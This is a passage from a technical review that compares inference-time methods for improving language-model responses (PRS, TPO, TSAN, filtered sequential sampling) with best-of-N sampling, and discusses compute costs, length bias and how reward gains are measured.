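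With 128 responses from Mistral-7B, rewards in the PRS pool had a higher average and a higher variance than with either kind of random sampling. Ye and Ng interpret this as broader exploration, but mixing drafts and revisions with different average rewards also increases the variance. In the worked example, the combined pool has a spread of 1.03, although drafts have a spread of 1.0 and revisions only 0.8. The variance of the revisions alone would be a better measure of how much they explore.

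Some models did better with the critique and others without it, but both versions beat the other methods. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a good draft in the prompt.

Ye and Ng also checked how often the best revision scored higher than the best draft. If revisions were no different from fresh drafts, the best of 16 would beat the best of another 16 half the time. Mistral-7B and the fine-tuned Llama 2 model exceeded 50%, and their rates generally rose with N. Tulu-2-13B-DPO stayed below 50%, so for most prompts its best revision did not outscore its best draft. PRS can still help such a model if the winning revisions score much higher than the drafts, since the losing ones only use up their share of the budget.

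Averaged over prompts, the best revision didn't consistently score higher than the best draft, but the best response from the two sets combined did. This is weak evidence for revision, because combining two sets of drafts would also raise the best score. The relevant comparison is between the combined set and N drafts.

### Wide or deep?

*Self-Refine*, a 2023 method, has a language model repeatedly revise its latest response. Ye and Ng strengthened it with a reward model. Their greedy version starts from one prompted draft, writes one revision, and keeps whichever has the higher reward. It then revises the response it kept and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

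Greedy revision is PRS with one response per layer. It often had lower rewards than the even split, which Ye and Ng attribute to poor exploration of first drafts. If the first answer to the timeline question is a long list of chart types, the prompt for each of the 31 later attempts contains that list or a later revision of it. Greedy revision is also slow because the model must generate its 32 responses one after another.

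There are many options between one layer and N layers. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) describes repeated sampling as going only wide and sequential refinement as going only deep, and proposes a tree search that can go wider or deeper at each step.

Ye and Ng tested intermediate depths in two ways. In the first version of their paper, they used a quarter of the budget for drafts, a quarter for revisions of the best draft, and half for revisions of the best response so far. This third layer raised rewards for Mistral-7B and the fine-tuned Llama 2 model, with larger gains at larger N, but did little or nothing for some other models, including WizardLM-13B and Xwin-LM-13B. Ye and Ng suggest that these models have a limited ability to keep improving their own text.

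The published version instead varied the depth from 1 to 16 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ArmoRM reward model and 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. With a budget of N = 16 responses, using more than two layers brought no further gain. At larger budgets, around four layers did better. Splitting 16 responses into eight layers leaves only two per layer, too few for a good chance of beating the current best, while splitting 128 into four layers leaves 32 per layer.

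Ye and colleagues went on to let the system choose its own shape. Their method, Tree Search-based Orchestrated Agents (TOA), writes one response at a time. Before each one, it decides which earlier response to revise, if any, and which of several language models should do the writing. It follows the branch with the highest

average reward + α · √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has already visited that branch. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Their setting for general instructions was α = 0.01. With N = 160, a branch with an average reward of 0.175 after 16 visits has a total of 0.183, while one with an average of 0.165 after a single visit has 0.197. TOA therefore tries the second branch next, although its only result so far was worse.

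As in PRS, the best tree depth for TOA grew with the budget, from a shallow tree at 64 responses per prompt to a deeper one at 640.

### Results from an independent judge

In Ye and Ng's benchmark tests, ArmoRM selected the responses and a GPT-4 model judged them, so no reward model evaluated the responses it had selected. The tests used 16 and 32 responses per prompt on six models: Mistral-7B, Mistral-Large, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-72B, all versions from 2023 or 2024.

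They report that PRS was consistently ahead of unprompted random sampling on two measures, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests. These are some of the results with 32 responses:

| Model and measure | Random sampling | PRS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 32.94% | 36.70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard | 68.2% | 72.2% |
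| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval, not length-controlled | 20.61% | 20.03% |

The Mistral-7B figure is a small drop on a measure that doesn't correct for length. A method with shorter responses can lose on this measure and still win on the length-controlled one.

These runs included no preference statement, so they show that revising the best draft can beat 32 independent responses to the same request, but not that it beats 32 responses to a request with a good preference statement. UltraRM's scores on the nine models favoured PRS in that second comparison, but GPT-4 was not used to judge it.

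Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 160 responses per prompt and two larger models from 2024. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-70B was 47.8% with random sampling and 52.8% with PRS. For Mistral-Large, the rates were 62.5% and 67.9%. The two methods' responses differed in length by at most 5%.

Random sampling would probably still trail PRS if it had the same amount of computation. PRS uses 1.5 to 1.7 times as many operations, so a fair comparison would give random sampling about 240 to 270 responses instead of 160. If rewards are normally distributed, going from 160 to 270 responses raises the expected best reward by 0.17 standard deviations. Going from 1 to 160 raises it by 2.67, and this increased Llama-3.1-70B's win rate from 38.1% to 47.8%. At that rate, the extra responses would add less than one point, leaving most of PRS's 5-point lead. This estimate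 assumes that win rates keep rising in proportion to rewards, which favors random sampling.

The wording of the revision prompt is a bigger concern. Ye and colleagues' prompt for general instructions asks for accuracy, coherence and reliability, with a focus on "conciseness and clarity". Random sampling had no such instruction. Some of PRS's gain could therefore come from telling the model what a good answer looks like, which a preference statement in every prompt could do without revision. To separate the effect of the wording from that of revision, a test would have to put the same wording in the prompts for all 160 independent responses.

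On translation into English from five languages, PRS also did better on measures that weren't used to select the translations. One of these, MetricX, estimates errors by comparing a translation with a human one. Its average fell from 1.57 to 1.36 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.55 to 1.41 for Mistral-Large. Translation has a fairly well-defined standard of quality, so an unstated preference is less likely to explain this gain. As the number of samples grew, however, PRS's scores from an outside model eventually started to fall, a sign of reward over-optimization.

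Ye and colleagues separated drafting from revising more clearly in tests that divided 160 responses equally among five large models. When the models worked independently, the best response had a length-controlled win rate of 58.6%, lower than Mistral-Large achieved alone. When each model revised the previous model's response, the win rate was 70.0%, and TOA reached 72.2%. In the most successful chains of revisions, a model seldom revised its own text. A second model may notice problems that the first tends to repeat, although the experiment doesn't show what the revisions changed.

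### Models trained on the selected responses

Ye and Ng designed PRS mainly to produce training data, and they also compared models trained on its output. Those models write one response per request, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about how a service should spend its sampling budget.

Ye and Ng compared their PRS-trained model with one trained on the best of 16 prompted responses, again with GPT-4 as the judge and 100 prompts for each new preference. The PRS-trained model won 59% to 41% on humour, 55% to 45% on thoroughness and 53.5% to 46.5% on conciseness. On clarity and professional tone, it won 50.5% to 49.5%, practically a tie. With so few prompts, even the result on humour could be partly luck.

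Results on other benchmarks were similar. The PRS-trained model beat ChatGPT's answers on 72% of 200 AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 64% for the model trained on prompted sampling. But on the second version of AlpacaEval, which used a stronger opponent, PRS scored 9.70% and prompted sampling 10.01%, according to the first version of the paper. When prompted for safe answers, both models wrote toxic text in 0.2% of cases. On their project page, Ye and Ng call prompted random sampling a strong baseline, which these results support.

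### Why an earlier response could help

Sriraman and Block's proof that best-of-N is close to optimal applies only to responses drawn independently from the same prompt. PRS changes the prompt halfway through, so the proof doesn't cover it. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) works out how much such a change could achieve.

A language model can be viewed as a mixture of writers with different styles. On this view, the model could continue a prompt that contains no answers as any of these writers. If the prompt already contains answers by one writer, the model is more likely to continue in that writer's style.

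Suppose 10% of the writers give short, referenced answers to the timeline question, and each of their answers has a 1 in 50 chance of being the ideal one. The other writers never produce it. An independent response then has a 1 in 500 chance of being ideal, so it takes about 1,500 responses to have a 95% chance of getting an ideal one. Once the prompt contains enough answers by the first group, each new response has almost a 1 in 50 chance of being ideal, and about 150 more responses are enough. No choice of earlier answers can raise the chance above 1 in 50, because that is the first group's own rate.

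Yu, Di and colleagues propose a simple method in which the model writes one response at a time, and every response whose reward passes a fixed threshold stays in the prompt for the next one. The method then returns the response with the highest reward. They prove that it can need fewer samples than any method based on independent responses, and report consistent improvements over best-of-N with the same reward model and number of tokens.

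The proof makes strong assumptions. The reward must correctly identify a single best answer, and the model must use earlier answers in its prompt as a guide to the next one, as it would if its training text consisted of runs of answers by the same writer. If the reward model is unreliable, the same mechanism would pull later responses towards the kinds of answers it scores too highly.

The theory also suggests why a preference statement and a good draft might partly replace each other. A statement such as "I prefer concise answers with references" points the model to the right kind of writer from the first response, without using any of the budget. The draft can then add information that the statement leaves out, such as a suitable structure or a relevant source. If a single sentence can fully describe the preference, we should expect splitting the budget to gain less over prompted sampling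 than over unprompted sampling.

### Models trained to revise

PRS relies on a general model's ability to improve its own text. *HelpSteer3* (2025) tested how much that ability limits the method. It collected feedback on model responses from more than 7,000 people, had other people edit the responses accordingly, and used the results to train two 70-billion-parameter models, one to write feedback and one to edit.

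The tests used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. When it criticized and revised its own single response, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 57.6% to 64.6%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 85.0 to 84.6. When the trained models did the criticizing and revising instead, the Arena-Hard score rose to 87.0. *HelpSteer3* attributes the difference between the benchmarks to difficulty, since AlpacaEval consists largely of simple questions. PRS keeps the drafts as a safeguard against poor revisions, which may explain why it still gained on Arena-Hard with Llama-3.1-70B.

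The study then compared larger budgets on Arena-Hard. Best-of-16 scored 88.5. Editing each of those 16 drafts once and choosing the best edit scored 90.2. However, this roughly doubled the number of responses generated, and the confidence intervals overlap. The best combination within the study's computing limits used 8 drafts, each edited with the help of 16 useful comments, and scored 91.0.

*HelpSteer3* estimates that this last system uses about as much compute as 16 ordinary responses, the same as best-of-16, but that seems to leave out most of the feedback. The system generated 64 comments on a draft to obtain 16 useful ones. Comments in the training data average 438 characters, so 64 of them come to about 28,000 characters, while the model's responses on another benchmark averaged 2,200. By this estimate, the system wrote as much text as 100 or more ordinary responses. Its 2.5-point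 lead over best-of-16 therefore doesn't reflect equal compute, and the study didn't test best-of-N beyond 16.

In a small test, human judges preferred the full system's response on 16 of 44 usable prompts and the original model's on 7, and found the two about the same on 21. The original model gave only one response per prompt, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer revised responses to the best of many independent ones.

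### Newer models and problems with definite answers

Ye and Ng did not test reasoning problems, and warned that models might struggle to improve their own answers to them. Later studies have compared independent and sequential attempts on such problems, mostly without a reward model, and their results conflict.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, independent solutions did better than solutions written one after another, especially for Qwen3 models and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Asking a model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems in its last solution.

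*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and equal budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, sequential refinement was 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points more accurate than a vote among independent answers. The two studies differ in their models, questions and ways of combining answers, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

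*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) helps explain why revision can fail. It tested *Self-Refine* and a related method, *Reflexion*, on mathematics with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. The study traced this to how poorly the models judged their own answers. Given the same set of candidate answers, letting the model choose one was less accurate than picking the most common answer.

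PRS uses a separate reward model to pick the best draft, so this weakness need not affect it. Still, the finding suggests that selection matters at least as much as revision. A developer who copies PRS but has the language model pick the best draft could lose the benefit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much more often at least one of ten attempts succeeds than a single attempt does. This gain tended to be smaller for more recently released models on all five benchmarks, including HealthBench, a set of open-ended conversations about health, where the rank correlation between gain and release date was −0.47. Even a perfect selector could gain no more than this from ten attempts, so best-of-N can improve newer models less on these tasks than it could older ones.

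That makes independent sampling easier to beat, but revisions may still not do better, because the newer model's first drafts may also leave less to correct. All the direct comparisons of PRS with random sampling used models from 2023 and 2024, so a developer with a current model would need to compare PRS(N,0) with PRS(N/2,N/2), using the same preference statement in both and an outside judge.

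## Do critiques and earlier attempts help more than extra samples?

PRS gained little from its written critique. Most of its advantage seemed to come from having a good draft in the prompt. Critiques have a much larger role in TPO, a method built around written comparisons of good and bad responses (Li, Hu and colleagues, *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, January 2025).

### Turning scores into instructions

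TPO generates N responses in an initial round and N more in each of D revision rounds, for a total of N × (D + 1).

1. The language model writes N responses, and the reward model scores them. TPO stores every response with its score.
2. The language model reads the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in the store and explains why the first is better.
3. It turns this explanation into instructions for improving the better response.
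4. It follows the instructions to write N new responses. The reward model scores them, and TPO adds them to the store.
5. TPO repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done D rounds, then returns the highest-scoring response in the store.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics. A response that listed five universities had the highest reward, −0.3, and one that mentioned only MIT had the lowest, −6.5. The language model's explanation was that the first response was more comprehensive, and its instructions were to add more detail, such as facilities and job placement rates.

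With the usual setting of N = 5 and D = 2, the language model writes 15 responses, two explanations and two sets of instructions, in seven steps that must run one after another.

### Gradients in name only

Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training. In training, a gradient is a list of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. TPO computes no derivatives, unlike GGRO, which computes the gradient of the reward. TPO also changes no weights and has no step size, and nothing in the mathematics implies that following the instructions will raise the reward.

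The language model receives only which response ranked first and which ranked last, not the scores. Five responses allow 20 such pairs, so the first round passes on at most 4.3 bits of information from the reward model. The rest of the explanation is the language model's guess. If the five-university answer scored well because of its formatting, the explanation might still attribute the score to its coverage.

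Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, try to get more information from each comparison by having the evaluator supply written feedback with it. They used this method to improve prompts, code and molecules, and found drug-like molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of more than 260,000 compounds. TPO gets no such feedback from its evaluator, because a standard reward model produces only a number.

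Comparing the best response with a bad one seems to help. Li and colleagues also tested a version that revised the best response without showing the worst one. Both versions raised the reward of a model without preference training, but TPO scored higher from the second round on. For models that already had preference training, the version without the comparison added little. These gains were measured with the same reward model that guided the revisions.

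### Fifteen responses against sixty

Li and colleagues compared TPO, using 15 responses, with the best of 30 or 60 independent responses on 100 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, TPO's answer won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60.

Counting only responses understates how much computation TPO uses, because the language model also writes critiques and rereads earlier text. Suppose a question takes 50 tokens, a response 500, and each explanation or set of instructions 400. TPO then reads and writes about 23,000 tokens, excluding the fixed wording of the prompts, which is about the same as for 42 ordinary responses. By this estimate, TPO used more computation than best-of-30 but less than best-of-60.

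The win over best-of-60 is therefore the more impressive of the two, but less certain. On 100 prompts, a method no better than best-of-60 would have about a 1 in 15 chance of winning at least 57.5% of comparisons.

More rounds can substitute for more responses per round. On HH-RLHF, two rounds of 15 responses reached about the same reward as three rounds of 10 or four rounds of 5. Including the initial responses, these settings use 45, 40 and 25 responses. The four-round setting uses the fewest responses but takes the longest, because it runs 13 steps in sequence, compared with 7 for the two-round setting.

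### Better answers or longer ones?

The main benchmark tests used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a 2024 model trained on example answers but not on preferences, with FsfairX as the reward model. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a DPO version of the same model on preferences from FsfairX. The models without TPO wrote one response per prompt.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
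|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 27.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| With TPO, 15 responses | 33.0% | 40.5% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| With TPO, 120 responses | 37.8% | 55.7% | 77.5% | 71.8% |
| DPO version | 32.3% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

With 15 responses, TPO raised the raw win rate by 23.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 5.2. Before TPO, the raw rate was 11 points below the length-controlled rate, and afterwards it was 7.5 points above. This reversal suggests that the answers went from shorter than the opponent's to longer, and that much of the raw gain came from the judge's bias toward longer answers. With 120 responses, the gap grew to almost 18 points. The robotics example shows how TPO could lengthen answers, since its instructions asked for more material.

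When win rates are adjusted for length, TPO with 15 responses did about as well as a single response from the DPO version. The Arena-Hard figures and the comparisons with best-of-N are not adjusted for length, so longer answers may have inflated those too.

Length can't explain the gain on MATH-500, whose mathematics problems have definite answers. But the table compares 15 responses with one, so part of the gain may come from selection alone. Li and colleagues did not test best-of-15 on these problems.

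TPO also helped models that already had preference training. Mistral-Small-Instruct, with 22 billion parameters, rose from 45.7% to 53.4% on the length-controlled rate and from 38.5% to 60.5% on the raw rate. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gained only 2.2 points on the length-controlled rate, but 13.6 on the raw rate.

On HH-RLHF, the average reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's new responses fell with each round of TPO. Li and colleagues conclude that TPO only works if a model follows instructions well enough. TPO keeps its first responses, so the final answer can't score lower than the best of them. But when the revisions get worse like this, the critiques and revisions are wasted, and it would have been better to use the same computation for independent samples.

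### A cost that comes back with every request

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per request, where one PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations. Training the DPO version took about 72,840 PFLOPs. They say a request uses less than 0.01% of that training compute, but these figures give about 0.013%.

This comparison sets the computation for one request against training that serves all later requests. After about 7,800 requests, TPO has used as much computation as the training did. A service with a million requests a day would reach that number in about 11 minutes. The estimate for training seems to leave out the five responses that Li and colleagues sampled for each training prompt, so the true break-even point is probably somewhat later. Even so, TPO saves computation only when few requests share the same preference, for instance when a developer is trying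 out a new reward model or a preference is likely to change soon.

### Merging several good responses

TPO revises one response at a time, even if another has a better opening or a clearer example. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) introduces TSAN, which tries to combine several responses. The language model analyses the four highest-scoring responses, writes a new one that merges their strengths, and then critiques and revises the result as in TPO. The name is another analogy, since "attention" here means a written analysis, not the numerical operation inside a language model.

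On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, TSAN and TPO were close. After three rounds, TSAN's length-controlled win rate was 18.6% and TPO's was 18.0%, while on MATH-500 TSAN scored 28.2% and TPO scored 32.0%. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, the length-controlled win rate was 61.6% for the model alone, 63.9% with TPO and 67.9% with TSAN. TPO lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 96% to 95%, so it added little on this newer model. TSAN also raised the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that TPO made worse.

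Response length is a concern with TSAN too. On Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model, five rounds of TSAN raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 68.4% to 71.7%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. Mo and colleagues estimate that TSAN uses 11.78 PFLOPs per request, about a quarter more than TPO. Their benchmark tables don't include best-of-N, so they don't show whether merging beats drawing more samples.

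### Putting only good attempts in the prompt

TPO shows the language model a bad response next to a good one, whereas reward-filtered sequential sampling, the December 2025 method of Yu and colleagues, adds a response to later prompts only if its reward reaches a threshold. Until a response reaches the threshold, the method is the same as best-of-N. In the experiments, each prompt contained at most the three most recent accepted responses.

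The proof that this can beat parallel sampling makes assumptions about the reward and the training text. It also assumes that the most suitable of the model's "writers" is more likely than any other, by at least a fixed factor, to produce each response that passes the threshold, so that these responses identify that writer. This assumption fails if the reward model favours something that any writer might produce, such as length.

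Let A be the number of independent samples that best-of-N needs, and B the number it would need if the most suitable writer wrote them all. Let C be the number of samples it takes to collect enough accepted responses to identify that writer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed with filtering is about

B + √(C × (A − B)), if A is greater than C

Suppose A is 500 and B is 50, as for the rare ideal answer to the timeline question. If one response in ten passes the threshold and three accepted responses are enough, C is 30, and filtering needs about 166 samples instead of 500. If A is no greater than C, the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage, because best-of-N would find a good answer before the filter had collected enough examples.

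Yu and colleagues tested the method on five sets of mathematics and science problems, using two small Qwen3 models from 2025 and a reward model that scores each solution from 0 to 1. Filtering was generally more accurate than both best-of-N and a sequential method that kept the latest three solutions whatever their scores, and it stayed ahead when all three had the same running time. On three of the five sets, including AIME 2025, the other methods gradually caught up at large budgets.

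Results on MATH-500 fit the prediction that earlier attempts matter most for hard problems. Without a filter, sequential sampling was slightly worse than best-of-N on the three easiest difficulty levels and much better on the two hardest. Sequential sampling with a filter beat both methods at every level.

Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 gave nearly the same accuracy on MATH-500, but 0.90 let in too many wrong solutions and 0.99 kept out too many useful ones. Keeping the three highest-scoring solutions so far, with no threshold, did worse, especially at small budgets. If every solution to a hard problem is wrong, this method still keeps three of them, and they lead later attempts towards the same mistakes.

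These experiments don't test the proof's mechanism very directly. In the proof, accepted answers are examples to imitate, but in the main experiments the models were warned that earlier solutions might contain errors and asked to write a short critique followed by a corrected solution, which is closer to revision. Filtering also performed best with a more neutral prompt, so the result doesn't depend on that wording, but it is still unclear whether the models were imitating the earlier solutions or correcting them.

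### How earlier attempts can narrow the search

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* found that independent solutions worked better on a set of programming problems, as they had on AIME 2025. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested three possible reasons.

The first explanation was that parallel sampling benefits from a vote or selection step. Giving sequential sampling the same step didn't close the gap. On the mathematics problems, even a perfect selector left the gap in place or widened it, so the sets of sequential solutions must have included a correct answer less often.

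The second was that long prompts make the models less accurate. The researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming question. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems without the extra code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length alone did not reduce its accuracy.

The third reason, a lack of exploration, had the most support. Sequential solutions resembled one another more than independent ones did, and the models reasoned for less time when earlier solutions were in the prompt. For example, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions to one problem used almost the same steps and both gave 147, when the correct answer was 735. The researchers also found attention patterns that copy from earlier text, whether or not the earlier solutions were correct.

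When the programming models received the errors from every test their code failed, including normally hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models. A real system would rarely have such complete feedback.

### Saying that an answer is wrong

*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training, but an experiment from October 2026 compared parallel and sequential sampling on AIME 2025, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base without further training. For a budget of k, parallel sampling drew k independent solutions. Sequential sampling started k/2 solutions and retried each one that failed. The retry prompt contained the failed solution, a correct statement that its answer was wrong and a request for something else.

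Parallel sampling was slightly better at very small budgets. At large budgets, the sequential method needed roughly 1,200 responses to match what parallel sampling achieved with 2,048, or about 1.7 times fewer. An attempt counted as a success if at least one solution was correct, so the test didn't measure how well a reward model could pick out the correct solutions.

The conflict with Google DeepMind's result is therefore smaller than it looks. In Google DeepMind's mathematics tests, the model had to answer again without knowing whether its last answer was right. Dao and colleagues used an answer key to choose which solutions to retry. Yu and colleagues filtered with a reward model, which gives some information about quality but is less reliable than an answer key. The evidence suggests that an earlier attempt helps when it comes with reliable information about its quality, and that otherwise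 the model is likely to copy its mistakes.

An instruction to be different can also prevent copying. Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, asked DeepSeek-V3.1 for place names in China until they had 500. They got only 11 distinct names when they requested one at a time, 22 when they requested five different names at a time, and 80 when they requested ten. Place names are very short, though, and with long solutions the model may reuse steps from earlier ones. For training on harder tasks, Kang and Zhang's method therefore has the model first write a series of different outlines and then expand each one independently. The same approach could produce varied first drafts for the timeline question.

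### What carries over to open-ended preferences

Copying probably does less harm on open-ended requests than in mathematics. Adding one good reference to a decent timeline answer improves it even if the rest is copied, whereas a near-copy of a wrong mathematical solution is still wrong. This may be why revision did well on general requests in the tests of PRS and TPO but often lost on competition mathematics.

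Reliable feedback is harder to get because no answer key can establish that a timeline answer is wrong. Dao and colleagues warn that an unreliable verifier would mark valid solutions as failed and stop the model from retrying bad ones, and they leave learned verifiers to future work. Yu and colleagues' filter uses a fixed threshold, but scores learned from ordinary comparisons have no fixed zero, so the filter would need a reward model like Rho and Lee's, which has one. TPO avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores, but it can then generate praise for the least bad of five poor responses.

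These experiments also leave out the simplest alternative, stating the preference in the prompt and drawing more samples. TPO's critiques may help partly by revealing which qualities the reward model scores highly. If detail is one of those qualities, asking for detailed answers could achieve some of the same gain without critiques. A fair test would compare TPO with random sampling with the preference stated in the prompt, at equal computation and using length-controlled win rates.

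TPO could do more harm than best-of-N when a user wants something that the reward model doesn't score highly. Li and colleagues' framework allows the prompt for the explanation to include a preference, such as brevity, but the reward model's scores still determine which response counts as the better one. If detailed answers score higher, the language model has to explain why the longest timeline answer suits a user who asked for a short one, and then write five more like it.

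## How is a gain in reward measured, and what does it mean?

Studies of sampling methods report gains in reward using different statistics, and the choice of statistic can determine which method looks better. Ye and Ng use three. They compare sampling methods by the average of the three highest rewards for each prompt, compare depths of PRS by the single highest reward, and compare revisions with drafts by the share of prompts on which the best revision scores higher.

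### The same scores can favour either method

Suppose two methods each write four responses to three prompts, and one reward model scores them all:

| Prompt | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 9, 7, 2, −6 |
| Tax | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, −2 |
| Recipe | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4, 2 |

Averaged over the three prompts, the usual statistics split evenly between the two methods:

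| Statistic | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of all responses | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Mean of the top three | 3.67 | 3.78 |
| Best reward | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| Share of prompts with the higher best reward | 67% | 33% |

Method A is better for a user who receives one response at random. With best-of-4, the user receives the highest-scoring response, so the best reward matters more, and B is ahead. But B's lead comes entirely from the timeline question. A's best response scores higher on the other two prompts, and the share of prompts counts each prompt equally, however large the gap. The top-three mean suits a developer who wants to keep several good responses per prompt as training data, but it doesn't describe anything a single user receives.

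A method can raise the top-three mean without improving its average response. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the top three of 16 responses score on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the average reward from 0 to −0.2 but widens the standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.3. The top-three mean then rises from 1.35 to 1.56. This helps best-of-16, whose expected reward rises from 1.77 to 2.10, but not a service that generates only one response. In Ye and Ng's test with Mistral-7B, PRS had both a higher average and a wider spread than random sampling, so its top-three mean reflects both effects.

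### What a gain of one point means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gain of 1 means that a labeller would prefer the new response 73% of the time, and a gain of 0.5 means 62%. This holds only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that these percentages match how often labellers actually prefer the higher-scoring response. Doubling every score would not change the rankings or the responses that best-of-N returns, but it would turn a gain of 0.5 into a gain of 1.

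Different reward models therefore have no common unit, and some do not use the Bradley–Terry scale at all. The average ArmoRM rewards in Ye and Ng's chart span about 0.01, which would mean a preference of only 50.2% on that scale. Yet when they used ArmoRM to select responses in their benchmark tests, GPT-4's win rates moved by several points.

An average gain can also hide how few prompts improved. Suppose a method raises the reward by 10 on one prompt in ten and changes nothing on the rest. The average gain is 1, but labellers who always preferred the higher-reward responses and were evenly split on the rest would choose the method's responses only 55% of the time. This may partly explain why AISP's average gain of 0.99 in one of Kanai and colleagues' tests came with only a modest lead in GPT-4's judgements.

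### Replacing scores with ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of units by converting each score to a rank. It defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half. If a timeline answer outscores 93 of 100 such responses, its calibrated reward is 0.93. "Calibration" here means conversion to a rank, not a check that a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

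Doubling every score or adding a constant does not change calibrated rewards. If no two responses tie, the reference model's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. A method's average calibrated reward is also its win rate against a single response from the reference model, with the reward model as judge. For best-of-16, this win rate is 16/17, or about 94%, because each of the 17 responses being compared is equally likely to score highest.

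Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 responses to each of 10 random prompts. On most prompts the scores were far from evenly spread, and the pattern varied between prompts. The same gain in raw score can therefore move a response past many other responses on one prompt and only a few on another.

The rank has to be estimated by drawing responses, and Balashankar and colleagues used 100 per prompt. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. The typical error is smaller. For a response with a true rank of 0.94, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.024. But 100 responses to one prompt are too few to reliably distinguish the average rank of the winner in best-of-16 (0.94) from that in best-of-64 (0.985), so that comparison needs many prompts.

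Ranks also inherit the reward model's mistakes and, as in the two-batch stopping rule, discard the size of each difference.

Balashankar and colleagues developed this calibration for training models that will later be used with best-of-N. They therefore compare models by "inference-time win rate", applying the same procedure to both models before judging their responses. Comparing the best of four responses from a trained model with one response from the original would favour the trained model even if training had done nothing. When both sides used best-of-4 and the training reward emphasized the top ranks, their method improved on the best earlier one by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries.

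### Who or what does the judging

Scoring responses with a second reward model, one that was not used to select them, can reveal gains that depend on quirks of the first. Balashankar and colleagues trained with a reward model based on PaLM 2 S, a Google model from 2023, and evaluated with the larger PaLM 2 M. The two belong to the same family, so they may share some errors.

The larger model agreed with people's recorded choices on 76% to 78% of pairs. This is comparable to human raters, who often agreed with one another less than 77% of the time in earlier studies. If a judge errs at random on 23% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 55%. Random errors therefore make gains look smaller, but systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, can make gains appear where there are none.

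A general language model such as GPT-4 can also act as the judge, and it can account for the user's preference if the prompt states it. One known bias of such judges is that they favour their own writing. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had three models judge the same responses. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 was 33% with GPT-4 as judge, 28% with Claude 3 Opus and 46% with Mistral Large itself. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, so this bias is more likely to mislead when the differences between models are small.

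Human judgements are the most direct evidence, but they cost more and have biases too. In Chatbot Arena, people submit their own requests and choose between responses from two anonymous models. Dubois and colleagues treat the resulting rankings as a "silver standard", because users may judge surface features rather than qualities such as factual accuracy.

A formula can measure how closely a response resembles an existing reference text, so no judge is needed. Pref-LaMP used researchers' own titles as the references. *PRMB* (2026) applied the idea to counselling conversations, using reward models to select from 16 responses and a similarity measure called BERTScore to evaluate the selected ones. The study describes BERTScore as a surface-level measure that doesn't fully capture whether a response is therapeutically appropriate. A helpful reply that takes a different approach from the reference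 could score badly.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval consists of 805 requests. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and returns the probability that it prefers the new response. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. To correct it for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model to the judge's preferences:

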